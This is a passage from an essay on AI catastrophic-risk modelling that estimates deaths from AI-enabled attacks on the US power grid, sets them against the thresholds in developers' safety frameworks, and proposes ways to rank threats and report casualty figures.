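A year-long national blackout would exceed either threshold at any death fraction in the table. It would kill 3.4 million people at 1 percent and 306 million at 90 percent. Van der Merwe's week-long blackout would also exceed both, killing about 6,000 people at the Texas rate. The death fraction affects whether a blackout exceeds a threshold only for smaller and shorter blackouts, and researchers have counted deaths in those, so the 90 percent figure isn't needed.

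The death and damage figures in the lower threshold are also roughly consistent. Van der Merwe's scenario costs about $143 per person per day ($100 billion ÷ 700 million person-days). If cost scales in proportion to person-days, $1 billion of damage corresponds to a million people without power for a week, and about 60 of them would die at the Texas rate. The money threshold can also be easier to reach in other ways. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, the study's level for catastrophic economic harm.

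The method of counting deaths can determine whether a blackout crosses a threshold. Officials in Spain and Portugal confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 blackout, which is below a threshold of 50, but one team estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain alone. After Hurricane Maria, the official count of 64 would not have met a threshold of "thousands" of deaths, but the estimate of 2,975 would have. A company that uses such a threshold should decide in advance whether to count official or excess deaths.

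AI developers rarely tie safeguards directly to a number of deaths. Bengio and colleagues summarise the safety frameworks of twelve developers as of late 2025. Eleven cover cyber risks in some form, but most set risk levels by what a model can do, and few use explicit numerical limits on risk. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The company uses its definition of severe harm earlier, when it chooses which abilities to track. To be tracked, an ability must have a plausible way to cause severe harm, and 5,000 deaths would meet that definition just as 300 million would.

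OpenAI's summary table includes a warning that a new biological weapons agent could cause "millions of deaths", but it refers only to "catastrophe" for cyberattacks.

OpenAI also requires that the harm be "net new", meaning that attackers could not achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. This requirement is harder for a grid attack to meet than the death-toll threshold. If the most capable states could already cause a very large blackout, AI does not make one newly possible for them, although it might for other attackers.

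Passing a threshold also doesn't make a scenario a good trigger for costly safeguards. Van der Merwe concluded that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger, and that a $10 billion attack, which seems qualitatively easier, might be more useful. If deaths and damage stay in proportion, the smaller attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week and cause about 600 deaths. That would pass OpenAI's lower threshold but not its higher one.

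### Ranking threats

The death fraction matters more when a safety team has to choose between threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly chance of an attack that collapses the national grid from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. AI also adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a different disaster that would kill 50,000 people:

other disaster: 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5 added deaths a year

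For the grid, the team can use the expected deaths per collapse from the worked case, which gives a year-long blackout a probability of 0.005, and multiply by the added chance of 2 in 100,000:

| Death fraction in a year-long blackout | Expected deaths per collapse | Added deaths a year | Which threat ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 36,000 | 0.7 | Other disaster |
| 7.7 percent | 149,000 | 3.0 | Other disaster |
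| 90 percent | 1.55 million | 31 | Grid collapse |

The grid collapse goes from last to first only because of the contested figure. Instead of arguing about whether 90 percent is right, the team can calculate the death fraction at which the ranking changes. The two threats are equal when a collapse causes 250,000 expected deaths (5 ÷ 0.00002). Shorter blackouts account for about 18,500 of these, so:

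250,000 − 18,500 = 0.005 × 340 million × death fraction

death fraction ≈ 14 percent

The ranking now depends on whether a year-long blackout would kill more than about 14 percent of Americans, averaged over good and bad outcomes. That share is in the range of the highest claims for deaths in North Korea's famine, which lasted several years. A team might reasonably conclude that the average is lower and rank the other disaster first, while noting that the order could change.

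Modelers should check how long a collapse is likely to last before debating the death fraction. If the chance that it lasts a year is 0.0005, even a 90 percent death fraction adds only about 3.5 expected deaths a year, and the other disaster still ranks first. For an attack that leaves the transformers intact, the chance of a year-long collapse should be closer to 0.0005, or lower.

### Human extinction

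Some AI risk models rank threats by their chance of ending humanity. For these, even the highest estimate for a US grid collapse is far too small:

306 million ÷ 8.3 billion people ≈ 3.7 percent of the world's population

The loss of American grain exports would cause more deaths abroad, but the total would fall far short of everyone on Earth. The model by Moersdorf and colleagues suggests that farmers would still harvest at least half of the main crops even if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure, which would cause a terrible famine but leave survivors.

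The word "catastrophic" can hide this difference. Harris and colleagues use it for events "up to and including" human extinction, so it covers both a regional disaster and extinction. A modeller who thinks a grid collapse could lead to extinction, for example by starting a nuclear war, should add the war as a separate step with its own probability. Otherwise the modeller is using the 90 percent figure as evidence for extinction, which it doesn't describe.

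### Discounting and complacency

People who worry about catastrophes have good reason to object to discounting the worst case. A planner who reads that a grid collapse would probably kill a few thousand people will prepare for a bad week, and may skip preparations that only a longer blackout needs, such as reserving diesel for water pumps and planning how to move grain. Waiting for better evidence may not help, because the first national collapse could also be the worst. Harris and colleagues similarly argue that severe, uncertain and irreversible risks from advanced AI call for a wide margin of safety. Bengio and colleagues also describe the opposite risk, that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work.

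The discounted figures are still large. One percent of Americans is 3.4 million people, more than die in a normal year from all causes. The illustrative average of 7.7 percent is 26 million. Either is enough to justify backup power for water plants, even for readers who don't believe the 90 percent figure.

Using the highest figure also has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. In the ranking example, it would move a safety team's time away from a threat that the team expected to kill more people. If the team used the highest figure for every threat, it would be comparing worst cases chosen by different people with different standards. Officials who later learned that the figure came from the nineteenth-century population might also distrust the sounder warnings about water and fuel.

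The objection is valid against reporting only the median, because the median alone gives planners no reason to prepare for a year-long blackout. Reporting the worst case separately, with its probability, would let planners prepare for it without treating it as the forecast.

### A template for reporting a casualty figure

A casualty figure in a threat model should come with its scenario, source, method, range and weight. The weight is how much the modeller relies on the figure, and why. The table gives all five for the two blackouts discussed above.

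| Field | Week-long regional blackout | Year-long national blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An attack cuts power to 100 million Americans for a week, and the rest of the country can send help. Excess deaths in the affected area. | All 340 million Americans lose power for a year, with no powered region nearby. Excess deaths in the United States in that year. |
| Source | GovAI for area and duration; death counts from New York in 2003 and Texas in 2021 | Counts from Puerto Rico, Iraq and North Korea for the low end; EMP Commission members' testimony for the high end |
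| Method | Excess deaths in real blackouts, scaled by population | Judgement, guided by partial comparisons; the high end is an inference from an earlier population |
| Range | About 1,100 to 6,000 deaths; more in extreme heat | 1 to 90 percent, or 3.4 million to 306 million deaths |
| Weight | Main estimate for outages of about a week | Illustrative weights of 70 percent on a 1 percent death fraction, 25 percent on 10 percent and 5 percent on 90 percent; average 7.7 percent, or 26 million deaths |

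The model should include the chance of each blackout separately from the death estimates, alongside the number of attempts and their chance of success. A later document with room for only one line should keep the scenario and the range together, as in "3.4 million to 306 million deaths if the whole United States loses power for a year".
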